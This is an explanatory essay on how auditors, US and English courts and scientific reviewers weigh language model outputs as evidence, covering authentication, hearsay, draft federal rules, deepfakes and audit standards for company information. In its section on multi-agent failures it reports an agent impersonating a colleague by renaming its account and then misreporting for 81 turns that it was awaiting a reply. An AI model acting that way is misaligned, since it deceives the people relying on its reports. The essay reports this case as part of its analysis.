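# Standards for treating language model outputs as evidence in audits, courts and science

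## Language models and the three institutions that weigh evidence

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write new text, such as prose, figures, labels or code, in response to an input. Its outputs now reach auditors who give opinions on company accounts, judges and juries, and scientists who review and build on one another's work. All of them have to decide what to believe, and they had rules for weighing information long before language models existed. The rules differ because the decisions differ, but each group must decide how much verification a claim needs before anyone relies on it. Verification is work that shows whether a particular output is correct. To rely on a claim is to act on it, or draw a further conclusion from it, as if it were true.

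Suppose a manufacturer has signed 5,000 supply contracts, many of which require it to buy a minimum amount of goods. The company has no full list of these obligations. An employee gives the contracts to a language model, which extracts the minimum payment still due under each one, adds the amounts and returns a total of $400 million.

The company prints the total in the notes to its annual accounts. Its auditor must decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion that the accounts, including this figure, contain no error large enough to matter to investors. A year later, one of the suppliers sues the company and offers the total at trial to prove that the company had promised to buy more than it could ever use. The judge must decide whether the jury may hear the figure, which is a separate question from whether it is right. Two economists, with the company's permission, then use the same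 total in a study of purchasing. The journal's reviewer must decide whether their method is sound enough, and described fully enough, for other researchers to use or contest the result.

A $3 million error would probably make no difference to the auditor of a large company. It could decide the lawsuit if all of it were in the one contract between the parties. The economists would care less about the size of the error than about its pattern, for example whether the model misread mostly foreign suppliers.

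### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. It computes how probable every possible next piece is, given the input and the text so far. The software then picks one at random, favouring the probable ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US federal judges, describes this process as using statistics to complete sentences.

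This is why the same prompt (the instruction a user gives) can produce different answers. Suppose a contract sets a minimum of $80,000, and an amendment forty pages later lowers it to $60,000. If the model gives the first figure a probability of 70% and the second 30%, about three in ten attempts would return $60,000, the correct answer. An operator can reduce the variation by having the software always take the most likely continuation, but here that would yield $80,000 every time. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025), a set of reporting rules by 22 researchers, points out that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. It also cites work in which changing only the prompt's formatting moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

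Providers, the companies that run the models, can also change a commercial model without changing its version name, and they retire old versions, so a figure that a model returned in March may be impossible to obtain again in December. Baker and Hobart write that, unlike a standard DNA test, the same AI tool may be more accurate at one time than at another, so an earlier court's ruling on it may have little value as precedent.

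The $80,000 could have come from the text of the contract, from a calculation, or from patterns in other contracts in the training data. The reader sees the same confident sentence in each case. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the guessing to the way developers train and grade models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting uncertainty always scores zero.

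*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's wording shows when it is guessing. It put 142 factual questions to five models, once in full and once without a key detail, such as the chief's name in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, only 27 of 471 answers mentioned that something was missing or stated an assumption. Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no word of doubt such as "might". The prompt's instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, and none of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026. The contracts total could still have the same problem. "How much have we committed to spend?" leaves unclear whether optional renewals count, and a model can choose either interpretation without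 mentioning it.

Many systems chain such answers. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, such as opening a file or sending a message, and using the result to choose the next. One agent might sort the 5,000 contracts, another read them, and another convert the currencies and add. If the sorting agent wrongly sets aside 200 contracts as expired, the total can be too low even if the addition is correct. Later agents may preserve, soften, correct or amplify an early false claim, and *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes ways to measure each of these effects.

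*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first fault. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, or roughly 60 of the 95, no agent acted on it. In another log, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The sample contains only failures, so it gives no estimate of how often agents fail, and a language model did the annotating. A text search of the logs, which needed no annotator, also found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding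 software had then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

### The auditor, the court and the journal

In a financial audit, the company's management prepares the statements and supplies most of the records behind them. An independent auditor then gives investors an opinion on whether the statements are fair in all material respects, meaning free of errors big enough to affect an investor's decision. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of publicly traded companies. Its *AS 1000* requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of assurance, without assuming that management is either honest or dishonest. The auditor is responsible for challenging the evidence, and must disclaim an opinion or withdraw if it remains insufficient. A mistaken opinion harms investors who bought or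 kept shares because of it, while needless doubt leads to extra fees and delays for the company.

The audit largely ends with the report. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2905*, the auditor has no duty to inquire further after the report's date unless new information appears. If the new facts would have changed the report, and people still rely on it, the company should tell them, and the auditor must act if the company refuses. From 15 December 2026, the PCAOB's *AS 2901* also governs how auditors respond to deficiencies found in a finished audit, unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report.

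In a jury trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear, which lawyers call gatekeeping, and the jury decides what to believe. The parties supply the evidence, and each may challenge the other's, chiefly by cross-examining witnesses. In US federal courts, the party offering an item must ordinarily show that the facts making it admissible are more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court set that standard, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has proposed writing it into their text. The committee also observes that nobody can cross-examine an AI process, so the opposing party loses its usual way of challenging evidence. A mistake harms identifiable people, who may lose money or, in a criminal case, their liberty. After the verdict and any appeals, the case is closed, with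 narrow exceptions.

Science has no equivalent of a verdict. Authors supply both the claim and the evidence for it. An editor decides whether to publish on the advice of a few reviewers, who usually read the paper without redoing the work. Later researchers each decide whether to build on it, and anyone may challenge it at any time by reanalysing the data or running a new study. If a finding is wrong, other groups may spend years on a false lead, or a doctor may follow the wrong result, and nobody may ever trace the harm to the paper. Because findings stay open to challenge, a journal can reasonably print some that later work will overturn, as long as the authors provide enough information for someone to discover the error.

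### The roles an output can play

How an output is used in an argument determines what needs to be verified. In a company's accounts, for example, a figure of $400 million is itself the claim, and it is either accurate enough or wrong.

A person can also use an output as one step in their analysis. An accountant might ask the model to list the contracts with unusual terms, read those in full and reach a conclusion about all the contracts. That conclusion rests on the accountant's own reading for the listed contracts and on the model's output for the rest, and the reliance on the model is easy to miss.

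When the economists have the model mark each contract as having or lacking an exclusivity clause, the output is a label or measurement. No single label matters much to them, but a pattern in the mistakes does. If the model misses the clause more often in older contracts, exclusivity will appear to rise over time even if it never rose. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), citing earlier work on annotation, notes that such labels need careful assessment before researchers treat them as the correct answers. Researchers have also used models to simulate survey respondents, but Baltes and colleagues found no compelling evidence that the simulations are accurate.

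The supplier's lawyer would probably present the total as a summary of other evidence. Under Rule 1006, *Summaries to Prove Content*, a federal court may admit a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of writings too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, if the other parties can inspect the originals. A total of amounts from 5,000 contracts seems to fit, although the rule's wording leaves unclear how much interpretation a "calculation" may contain. Lawyers distinguish such summaries from illustrative aids, which help a jury follow other evidence, and a committee's reporter makes the same distinction in minutes from the U.S. Courts.

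Finally, the output may be the object under study. A researcher investigating how several models misread contracts needs to keep the misreadings, because correcting them would destroy the data. Similarly, in a lawsuit over what a company's chatbot told a customer, the parties need to establish what the chatbot wrote, and the customer's whole complaint may be that it was false.

The same file of 5,000 readings could be used as evidence in an audit, a court case and a scientific study within a year, but work that is sufficient for one of these uses may be worthless for another.

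### Why "always check" and "never rely" both fail

Rereading all 5,000 contracts at half an hour each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. According to *ContractEval* (2025), manual contract review can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes only to confirm that nothing is seriously wrong. A company that must review every contract again by hand gains nothing from the model. If "always check" means checking only some of the contracts, the rule doesn't specify how many or which ones.

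The rule "always check" also fits badly with what each institution does. An auditor needs reasonable assurance, which has never required inspecting every record. A judge who settled the accuracy of the total before admitting it would be doing the jury's work. The journal's reviewer may have no access to confidential contracts and no way to run a retired model. Baltes and colleagues ask reviewers to look for "reasonable efforts" towards reproducibility (getting the same result again from the same data, code and settings) and not to reject a study for missing a goal that nobody could reach. The rule does work where checking is quick. Baker and Hobart report that some federal judges have ordered lawyers who use generative AI to affirm that they verified its accuracy, and a lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes.

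A ban on relying on model outputs would be hard to apply in an audit, because the model's figure is already in the company's accounts and stays there whether or not the auditor trusts it. The people who would otherwise read the contracts also make mistakes. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) cites earlier studies of contract review in which models matched or exceeded human accuracy and took less time and money. In science, a ban would forbid research on the models themselves and make some research that uses them unaffordable. Baltes and colleagues cite a labelling job that took a model two days and $122.08, compared with several weeks and $4,508 for paid crowd workers. In court, a ban would sometimes keep true evidence from the jury. Commenters on a proposed federal rule for AI evidence disagreed even over the milder restriction of always requiring an expert to vouch for the system. The Advisory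 Committee on Evidence Rules now favours a draft that ordinarily requires the expert but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances, though it has postponed action on the rule.

Another weakness of uniform rules is that errors can cluster in a few documents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested whether six models could recover a clause hidden from each of 119 recent commercial contracts. The models succeeded 87% of the time, but fifteen contracts accounted for about three quarters of the errors. All six models failed on the same five contracts, so a second opinion from another of the six would not have exposed those mistakes. Some of these shared failures may come from faulty questions, because a model generated the test items. Accuracy was unrelated to the length of the contract or the clause, so a reviewer with time to check only fifteen contracts could not have found the hard ones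 by picking the longest.

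## What an output is offered to prove, and what kind of source a model is

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already flown. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy allowed no claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Moffatt's evidence included a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and it may not have been a language model, but the same reasoning would apply to one.

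Moffatt used the screenshot to show that the chatbot had given this answer. Nobody argued that the answer was correct, and the claim depended on it being wrong. The tribunal therefore only had to establish that the screenshot was authentic, meaning that it was what Moffatt said it was. If a traveller offered the same screenshot to prove that the airline's policy did allow late claims, authenticity would not be enough. The tribunal would also need some reason to think that the chatbot described the airline's policies correctly.

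*Can Algorithms Be Declarants?* (Newkirk, 2025) begins with a chatbot that tells a user the filing deadline for a personal injury claim. The conversation is good evidence of why the user filed late but poor evidence of the deadline, which a judge can find in the statute. The user's messages can also be evidence on their own. If a prosecutor offers a suspect's question about poisons, the jury must decide whether the suspect typed it and why, and the accuracy of the model's reply hardly matters.

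### How a party authenticates a log

In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what that party claims it is. A judge who thinks a chat log is only 40% likely to be genuine must still treat it as authenticated if a reasonable jury could find that it is probably genuine.

Often a witness, such as the user who recognises the conversation, supplies the evidence of authenticity. For machine output, Rule 901(b)(9) also allows the proponent to describe the process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result". Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can make that showing in a signed certificate, so the party need not call a live witness.

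The phrase "accurate result" is easy to misread. Suppose an engineer at the model's provider certifies that the company's servers store every prompt and reply, and that the exported file matches the stored text. This shows that the system copies accurately, but if the model missed an amendment and returned a contract's old minimum, the log is an accurate copy of a wrong answer. Under the committee note to Rule 902(13), a certificate for a computer output, such as a spreadsheet, establishes only that the output came from the computer, and the other side may still object that the information is unreliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules repeats the point in its notes to draft Rule 707, the proposed reliability test for AI evidence. If an output is used in place of an expert's opinion, a certificate is not enough to admit it.

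Courts have sometimes confused authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss the rule. In a case about Google Earth screenshots of a roof, a Louisiana court relied on an earlier opinion requiring the proponent to establish Google Earth's reliability and accuracy, which is much harder than showing that the images came from Google Earth. In New York, the government offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages between a defendant and other people, with a certificate of authenticity. The judge refused to admit them all in advance because the certificate did not establish the information's "origins or reliability". Doubt about origins concerns authenticity, since the messages might not be the defendant's. Reliability is a separate objection,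 but the rule's wording led the court to treat the two as one.

The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because it concerns a system that generates items, whereas the other examples in Rule 901(b) help to authenticate a particular item. Daniel Capra, the scholar who drafts rules for the Advisory Committee, agrees that the wording confuses authenticity with reliability, but worries that repeal would make it harder to authenticate readings from simple machines such as electric scales. The essay found no such machines in its 19 cases, almost all of which concerned phones, computers and similar devices. Thirteen of the opinions mentioned testimony from a knowledgeable witness as another way to authenticate the evidence. Parties seldom litigate a weight reading far enough to produce a written opinion, so the sample cannot settle the matter.

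### Fabricated items and draft Rule 901(c)

The low bar in Rule 901(a) causes trouble when a convincing forgery costs almost nothing to make. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal case in Virginia, the defendant claimed that a recording of a phone call was a deepfake, a fake made with generative AI. The court found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. In the agenda book for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Capra objects that deepfakes are a problem precisely because they can fool people who know the voice.

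New York's highest court was much stricter in *Matter of M.S.* (2026), a family case about videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. It held, by four votes to three, that the party offering the videos had not properly authenticated them. The furniture in the videos matched the real room, but the court gave this little weight because forgers usually start from real footage. The dissenting judges answered that any party could now call a video a deepfake without evidence and leave the other side to disprove it.

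Draft Rule 901(c) would avoid both results by placing a burden on each party. A party who claims that an item is an AI fabrication must first present enough evidence, beyond the accusation itself, for a reasonable person to find that it is one. If the challenger succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The judge who thinks a log is 40% likely to be genuine would then have to exclude it.

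The draft covers text as well as sound and images, but it would do little about fake chat logs, because anyone can make one without generative AI by altering a conversation in a text editor and taking a screenshot. When the Justice Department worried that defendants might use the rule against images that prosecutors themselves describe as AI-generated, Capra replied that it would not apply, because nobody would be offering the images as something they are not. The same reasoning excludes a genuine log offered as the words of a model, even when every statement in it is false.

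The committee has kept the draft in reserve, mainly because it found few examples of courts facing the problem. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial judges, and 931 of them (45%) replied. Only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge, a count that cannot include fakes nobody noticed. Among the judges who had not encountered one, 82% said they would already require some initial showing, as the draft would, and a narrow majority still wanted the rules amended.

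Committee members also disagreed about whether deepfakes differ from older forgeries, which courts have long handled under the existing rules. Some pointed out that anyone who knowingly offers fake evidence already commits a crime. The Justice Department feared that defendants would raise the issue at the last minute and force prosecutors to find an expert. Its representative asked how a challenger could make the first showing if nobody can detect the fakes. Capra conceded the difficulty, but suggested that the device an item came from, or the genuine files around it, could reveal a fake. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing case, one video's metadata listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, although the plaintiffs' account required a feature that only the iPhone 15 and later models have.

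Members who wanted to act noted that even a rule published for comment in summer 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028. The committee chose instead to question technical experts and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting.

### Four answers to what a model is

A party that wants the jury to believe what a model wrote must do more than show that the log is authentic. What else it must show depends on what kind of source the law takes a model to be. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. His argument appears in the abstract of a forthcoming article, which Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces.

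The testimony gets past three rules of evidence. Witnesses must have personal knowledge, and the officer saw the answer on the screen. The limits on opinions from non-experts apply to the witness's own opinions, and this one is ChatGPT's. The ban on repeating what others have said covers only statements by persons. A judge could still exclude the testimony as misleading but would not have to.

Two more familiar machines, a breath-test device and a spreadsheet, make useful comparisons. The device prints a blood alcohol level of 0.09%, just over the usual American driving limit of 0.08%. The spreadsheet adds 5,000 amounts that clerks have typed in and displays the total.

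Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) argues that a machine can be a source like a human witness. A person's statement can be false in ways that its words do not reveal, so anyone who believes it relies on the speaker's credibility. Anyone who believes a machine's statement may rely on the machine in the same way. If so, Roth argues, courts should give juries the means to test the machine's credibility, as they do with a witness. She finds the existing law incoherent. Courts have treated machine outputs as hearsay, as physical evidence, or as methods behind a human expert's opinion.

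Roth's argument requires only that a machine can be wrong for hidden reasons, such as a flaw in its design or analysis, not that it has beliefs or intentions. For example, most American breath-test devices assume that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The true ratio varies between people, so a device that works exactly as designed can still give a misleading result for a particular driver. Roth would therefore let the other side examine and test a machine before trial, and would have courts instruct juries about its weaknesses. A spreadsheet total needs less scrutiny, because anyone with the entries can add them again.

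The comparison with a witness is weaker for ChatGPT's output about the culprit. Unlike an eyewitness, ChatGPT did not see anything and had only the officer's description and the patterns in its training data, so the most useful person to question would be the officer, about what the prompt contained. A lawyer could ask the model follow-up questions, but its replies would be new text that might not reveal how it arrived at the earlier answer.

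A model could be treated as an instrument. People trust a thermometer because they have compared it with known temperatures. A model is also a physical process that people can test against known answers, so perhaps they should trust it on the same terms. A breath-test device fits this description well, because a technician can test it on a sample with a known alcohol content, and the next driver's sample poses the same kind of problem. A spreadsheet's addition fits too, although testing the addition will not reveal that a clerk typed the wrong amount.

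Nobody has a set of comparable solved crimes, written up the way this officer wrote up this one, on which to test whether ChatGPT names the right person. Even with such a set, a small change in the prompt's wording might change the answer. The model that extracts minimum payments from supply contracts is closer to an instrument, because it does one narrow job many times and people can check its answers against the contracts.

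Philosophers have a related dispute over whether believing what someone tells you differs in kind from believing a gauge. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), argues that it does. A speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth and invites you to rely on that, whereas a photograph is evidence whatever anyone intends by it. On this view, nobody gives an assurance when a model produces a sentence, so a reader who wants one must find a person who will vouch for the output. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), argues instead that we believe witnesses because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts. If Hume is right, a model can be judged the same way as a witness, by how often it has been correct on matters of this kind.

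Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), take a middle position. They deny that machines testify in the full sense, but allow that an output can count as "quasi-testimony" when its designers model it on human speech and its users hold it to similar standards. This describes the experience of using chatbots better than either rival view does, but leaves open how much to believe them. In the officer's case, nobody has vouched for ChatGPT's conclusion, as Moran would want, or shown the jury that it has a record of success at identifying criminals, as Hume would want.

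Courts accept many business records without hearing from every clerk who worked on them. Organisations keep these records routinely and depend on them, so mistakes tend to come to light. Software logs are routine records too, so a court could admit a model's outputs on the same basis.

The argument supports using the record to prove that an exchange took place, but not to prove that its content is true, because a business record is trusted on the basis that a person with knowledge supplied the information. If clerks recorded each payment as it fell due, the spreadsheet's figures come from them, and the total is only arithmetic. When a model extracts the amounts from 5,000 contracts, no person with knowledge has supplied them. A breath-test printout is a good record of what the device displayed, and the officer's saved conversation is a good record of what ChatGPT wrote, but in both cases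 the jury still needs a reason to believe the source.

A model can be treated as an expert's tool. Experts use many devices they did not build. A toxicologist can explain a breath reading and its margin of error, and an accountant can explain a spreadsheet. The expert explains the method and takes responsibility for the conclusion, and the judge tests the reliability of both under Rule 702. On this approach, a model needs no legal status of its own, just as a microscope needs none.

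The approach fails when the expert only repeats someone else's conclusion. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a drug expert had explained the basis for an opinion by passing on an absent analyst's findings. The US Supreme Court held that doing this with an analyst's testimonial statements violates the defendant's right to confront witnesses. An expert can repeat a model's conclusion in much the same way, although the decision concerned statements by a person. Experts who rely on models also face awkward questions. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) reports on one in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create a report.

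The larger difficulty is that Bellin's officer is not an expert and does not claim to be one. If the law treats a model only as an expert's tool, it needs another rule for people who use the tool without the expertise, and Draft Rule 707 is an attempt to write one.

### Bellin's proposal to count AI statements as hearsay

Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the current trial, offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies. An officer cannot ordinarily testify that a neighbour named the defendant, because the jury would have to believe a neighbour whom nobody has questioned in court. Bellin proposes extending the definition to statements by artificial intelligence, so that the officer could not repeat ChatGPT's conclusion either.

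The proposal also fits the distinction in Moffatt's case. Hearsay law does not bar a statement that a party offers only to show that someone made it or how it affected the person who heard it. Moffatt's screenshot would be allowed for those purposes, but a traveller who offered it to prove the airline's policy would need some further ground.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the hearsay rule probably does not suit AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Courts exclude a neighbour's out-of-court remark partly so that the prosecutor will bring the neighbour to testify. If the source can never testify, exclusion cannot produce better evidence and may keep accurate evidence from the jury.

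Bellin answers that the wider definition would not exclude every AI statement, because the exceptions to the hearsay rule are well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad. Several of them already cover people whom nobody can question. In a homicide trial, for example, a court may admit a dying victim's statement about the cause of death. If the law can accept a substitute for cross-examination there, it has reason to look for one for models too, and the fact that they cannot be questioned does not show that hearsay law is the wrong framework. Roth, in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, also groups machines with absent speakers, because cross-examination cannot expose the flaws of either, but concludes that the current rules give parties too few ways to test them.

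The harder problem for Bellin is that judges trust many statements admitted under hearsay exceptions for reasons that apply only to people. An evidence blog at Pace University gives the example of the excited utterance, a remark about a startling event by someone still under its stress. Courts admit such remarks on the theory that a shocked person has little chance to invent a story. An AI system does not get startled, so this reasoning does not apply to it.

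A few exceptions do not depend on a speaker's state of mind. One admits market reports and similar compilations on which people in an occupation generally rely. Another, the residual exception, lets a judge admit a statement that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. Bellin's proposal would rely mainly on these exceptions, and they affect the three examples differently.

- **The officer.** No exception fits, because nobody can point to a guarantee that ChatGPT identifies culprits correctly. The court would exclude the testimony, which is the result Bellin wants.
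- **The breath test.** The outcome depends on the definition of artificial intelligence. If it includes the device's software, prosecutors would need an exception for a kind of evidence that courts have accepted for decades.
- **The spreadsheet.** Adding a column is not artificial intelligence on any ordinary definition, and the typed amounts are already statements by people. If a model extracted the amounts, the party offering the total could invoke the residual exception by showing, for example, that lawyers had reread a sample of the contracts and found few errors.

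In that last case the judge would be asking whether the method gives trustworthy results for this kind of question, which is close to the test in draft Rule 707. The proposals differ more in what happens without such proof. Draft Rule 707 ordinarily requires an expert, while hearsay law has categories that admit evidence with no inquiry into reliability. One of them covers a party's own statements. The supplier who sues the manufacturer over its $400 million total could use that category today, because the company adopted the figure when it printed it in its accounts. The company would have little ground to object that it had no chance to question the source, since the statement counts as its own.

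England and Wales have a narrower rule for machines in criminal trials. When a statement of fact comes from something other than a person but depends for its accuracy on information a person supplied, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires the party offering the statement to prove that the information was accurate. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) summarises an article that applies the Act's hearsay rule to chatbots.

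For a spreadsheet, section 129 focuses on the typed amounts, where the errors are likely to be. For a breath test, it preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated. An officer who offered ChatGPT's conclusion would have to prove that the information behind it was accurate. That information could include the officer's own prompt and whatever the model had learned from millions of strangers, which nobody could prove accurate.

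## Accuracy and completeness of information a company gives its auditor

A judge can keep a model's output from the jury, but an auditor has to deal with whatever figures the company has put in its accounts. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 1105* governs audit evidence, which it defines as all the information an auditor uses in reaching the conclusions on which the audit opinion rests, including information that contradicts the company's claims.

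Audit evidence must be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and an auditor needs more when the risk of a material error is higher. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, meaning its relevance and reliability. Better evidence reduces the need for corroboration, but more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. For example, if a model misreads contract amendments, an auditor who runs the same contracts through it ten times still has weak evidence.

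Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the claim under test, which auditors call an assertion. Several assertions underlie the manufacturer's $400 million total, including that the obligations exist, that the amounts are right and that none is missing. Reading fifty contracts from the company's list can support the first two, but it cannot show whether the list omits any contracts. The standard therefore makes relevance depend partly on whether a test is designed to detect overstatement or understatement.

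Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. The PCAOB standard gives four general rankings:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it.
- Information from the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as a second person's approval.
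- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies. The reliability of a document that someone has converted into electronic form depends on the controls over the conversion.

A table of amounts that the company's own model extracted from scanned contracts does badly on all of these unless the controls are strong. It comes from inside the company, reaches the auditor second-hand, and has been converted twice, from paper to scan and from scan to table. An employee's assurance that the table is right would not make up for these weaknesses, because under the same standard, inquiry of company staff alone is never enough to support a conclusion about a relevant assertion.

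### The rules for information from the company

Auditors call reports, lists and calculations that the company makes "information produced by the entity", or IPE. Under paragraph .10 of AS 1105, an auditor who uses such information as evidence should test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. The auditor should also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. Information is accurate if what it contains is correct, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it.

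Many other countries use or adapt the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). CPA Canada, the national body for Canadian accountants, explains the current rule through Canada's version of ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence. The auditor evaluates whether the company's information is reliable enough for the purpose, which includes, "as necessary in the circumstances", obtaining evidence about its accuracy and completeness and judging its precision and detail. The American paragraph offers a choice between two kinds of testing, while ISA 500 leaves the auditor more discretion over how much work to do. An auditor checking an important figure would probably do much the same work under either.

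Companies also give auditors information that they received from others, such as bank statements and customers' orders. The PCAOB's older standards did not specify what an auditor should do with it, so the board added paragraph .10A. The board explained this in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves PCAOB standards. The paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for companies that follow the calendar year, it first applies to audits of the 2026 accounts.

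Paragraph .10A covers external information that the company provides in electronic form. The auditor should understand where it came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor should then test whether the company modified the information and evaluate the effect, or test the controls over the process. According to PCAOB staff guidance (2025), the paragraph does not prescribe particular procedures or their extent.

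On a natural reading, using a model to extract information can change which paragraph applies to it. If a landlord emails a lease as a PDF and the company forwards the file to its auditor, paragraph .10A applies, and the main concern is that somebody altered the file. If the company instead sends a table of rents that a model extracted from the PDF, the company produced the table, so paragraph .10 applies. An auditor who uses both documents has to establish that the PDF is unaltered and that the table reflects it.

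### Testing a receivables ageing report

A receivables ageing report lists the invoices that customers have not paid and sorts them by how late they are. Suppose a company estimates how much customers will never pay by assuming a loss of 2% on invoices less than 30 days late, 10% on those 30 to 90 days late and 50% on anything later. If the report mistakenly puts $1 million of invoices more than 90 days late in the first group, the expected loss on them falls from $500,000 to $20,000, and the company's reported profit before tax is $480,000 too high.

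The auditor might start by comparing the report's total with the sales ledger it draws on and with the accounts. The totals should match, and the auditor investigates any difference.

The report's logic is the rule that calculates a debt's age from a date. If the software counts from the day someone last edited the invoice instead of the day payment was due, correcting a customer's address would make an old debt look new. The auditor can recompute all 12,000 ages in a spreadsheet, or read the rule and try it on a few invoices in each group, including one exactly 90 days late.

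Parameters are the settings an employee chooses when running a report, such as the date and the subsidiaries to include. Even software that works correctly will produce the wrong figures if the employee enters 30 November instead of 31 December. The auditor can watch an employee run the report, or rerun it with the right settings and compare the results.

To test accuracy, the auditor picks lines from the report and traces each back to the invoice, the customer's order and the delivery record, checking the amount and the due date. To test completeness, the auditor starts from records that weren't derived from the report, such as the warehouse's delivery records. The auditor picks deliveries and checks that each led to an invoice that either appears in the report or has been paid. Starting from the report would not work, because a missing invoice has no line to pick.

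Finally, the report must be detailed enough. A report with a single balance for each customer could be accurate and complete but would not let the auditor check which invoices are late.

Auditors sometimes fall short on this work even with ordinary reports. A June staff paper for Australia's auditing standard-setter, the AUASB (2026), describes recurring problems the IAASB has identified in inventory audits. One is that auditors do not evaluate the accuracy and completeness of the company's period-end inventory reports.

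### The same test on lease terms that a model extracted

Suppose a retail chain rents 1,200 shops. Under accounting rules, a tenant records a liability for the rent it still owes, discounted to present value. This includes rent for any renewal period the tenant is reasonably certain to use. An employee gives the leases to a language model, which fills in a table with one row per lease, showing the start date, length, rent, future increases and renewal options. Ordinary software then calculates each liability.

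One of the chain's shops might have a lease with five years left, an option to renew for five more, and rent of $100,000 due at the end of each year. At a discount rate of 6%, five payments are worth about $421,000 today and ten are worth about $736,000. If the chain is reasonably certain to renew and the model misses the option, the accounts leave out about $315,000. Even a perfect reading of the lease would not show whether the chain will renew, because that is a judgement for its management.

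There is more evidence of concern about companies' use of AI in financial reporting than of how common it is. The IAASB's *Technology Position Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) records a suggestion from some stakeholders that auditors may need their own technology-based procedures to respond to the risks. The catalogue also notes that technology may improve companies' reporting, for example through better automated controls.

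The tests of the ageing report carry over to the lease table unevenly.

| Step | Ageing report | Lease table from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Compare the total with the ledger | Check that the folder holds every signed lease and amendment, with no missing or illegible pages |
| Logic | Read the rule or recompute the ages | Recompute the liabilities; the extraction follows no rule that anyone can read |
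| Parameters | Check the date and the subsidiaries | Check the prompt, the model version, the sampling settings and how the software split long contracts |
| Accuracy | Trace lines to invoices | Trace rows to signed leases, including later amendments |
| Completeness | Start from delivery records | Start from the leases themselves, rent payments and lists of shops |

The tracing steps still work because they don't depend on how the report was produced. A signed lease is also good evidence, since the landlord agreed to its terms. Leases take longer to check than invoices, however, because any amendment can change the rent. Comparing an invoice with a line in a report may take a minute, while checking a lease with four amendments may take an hour.

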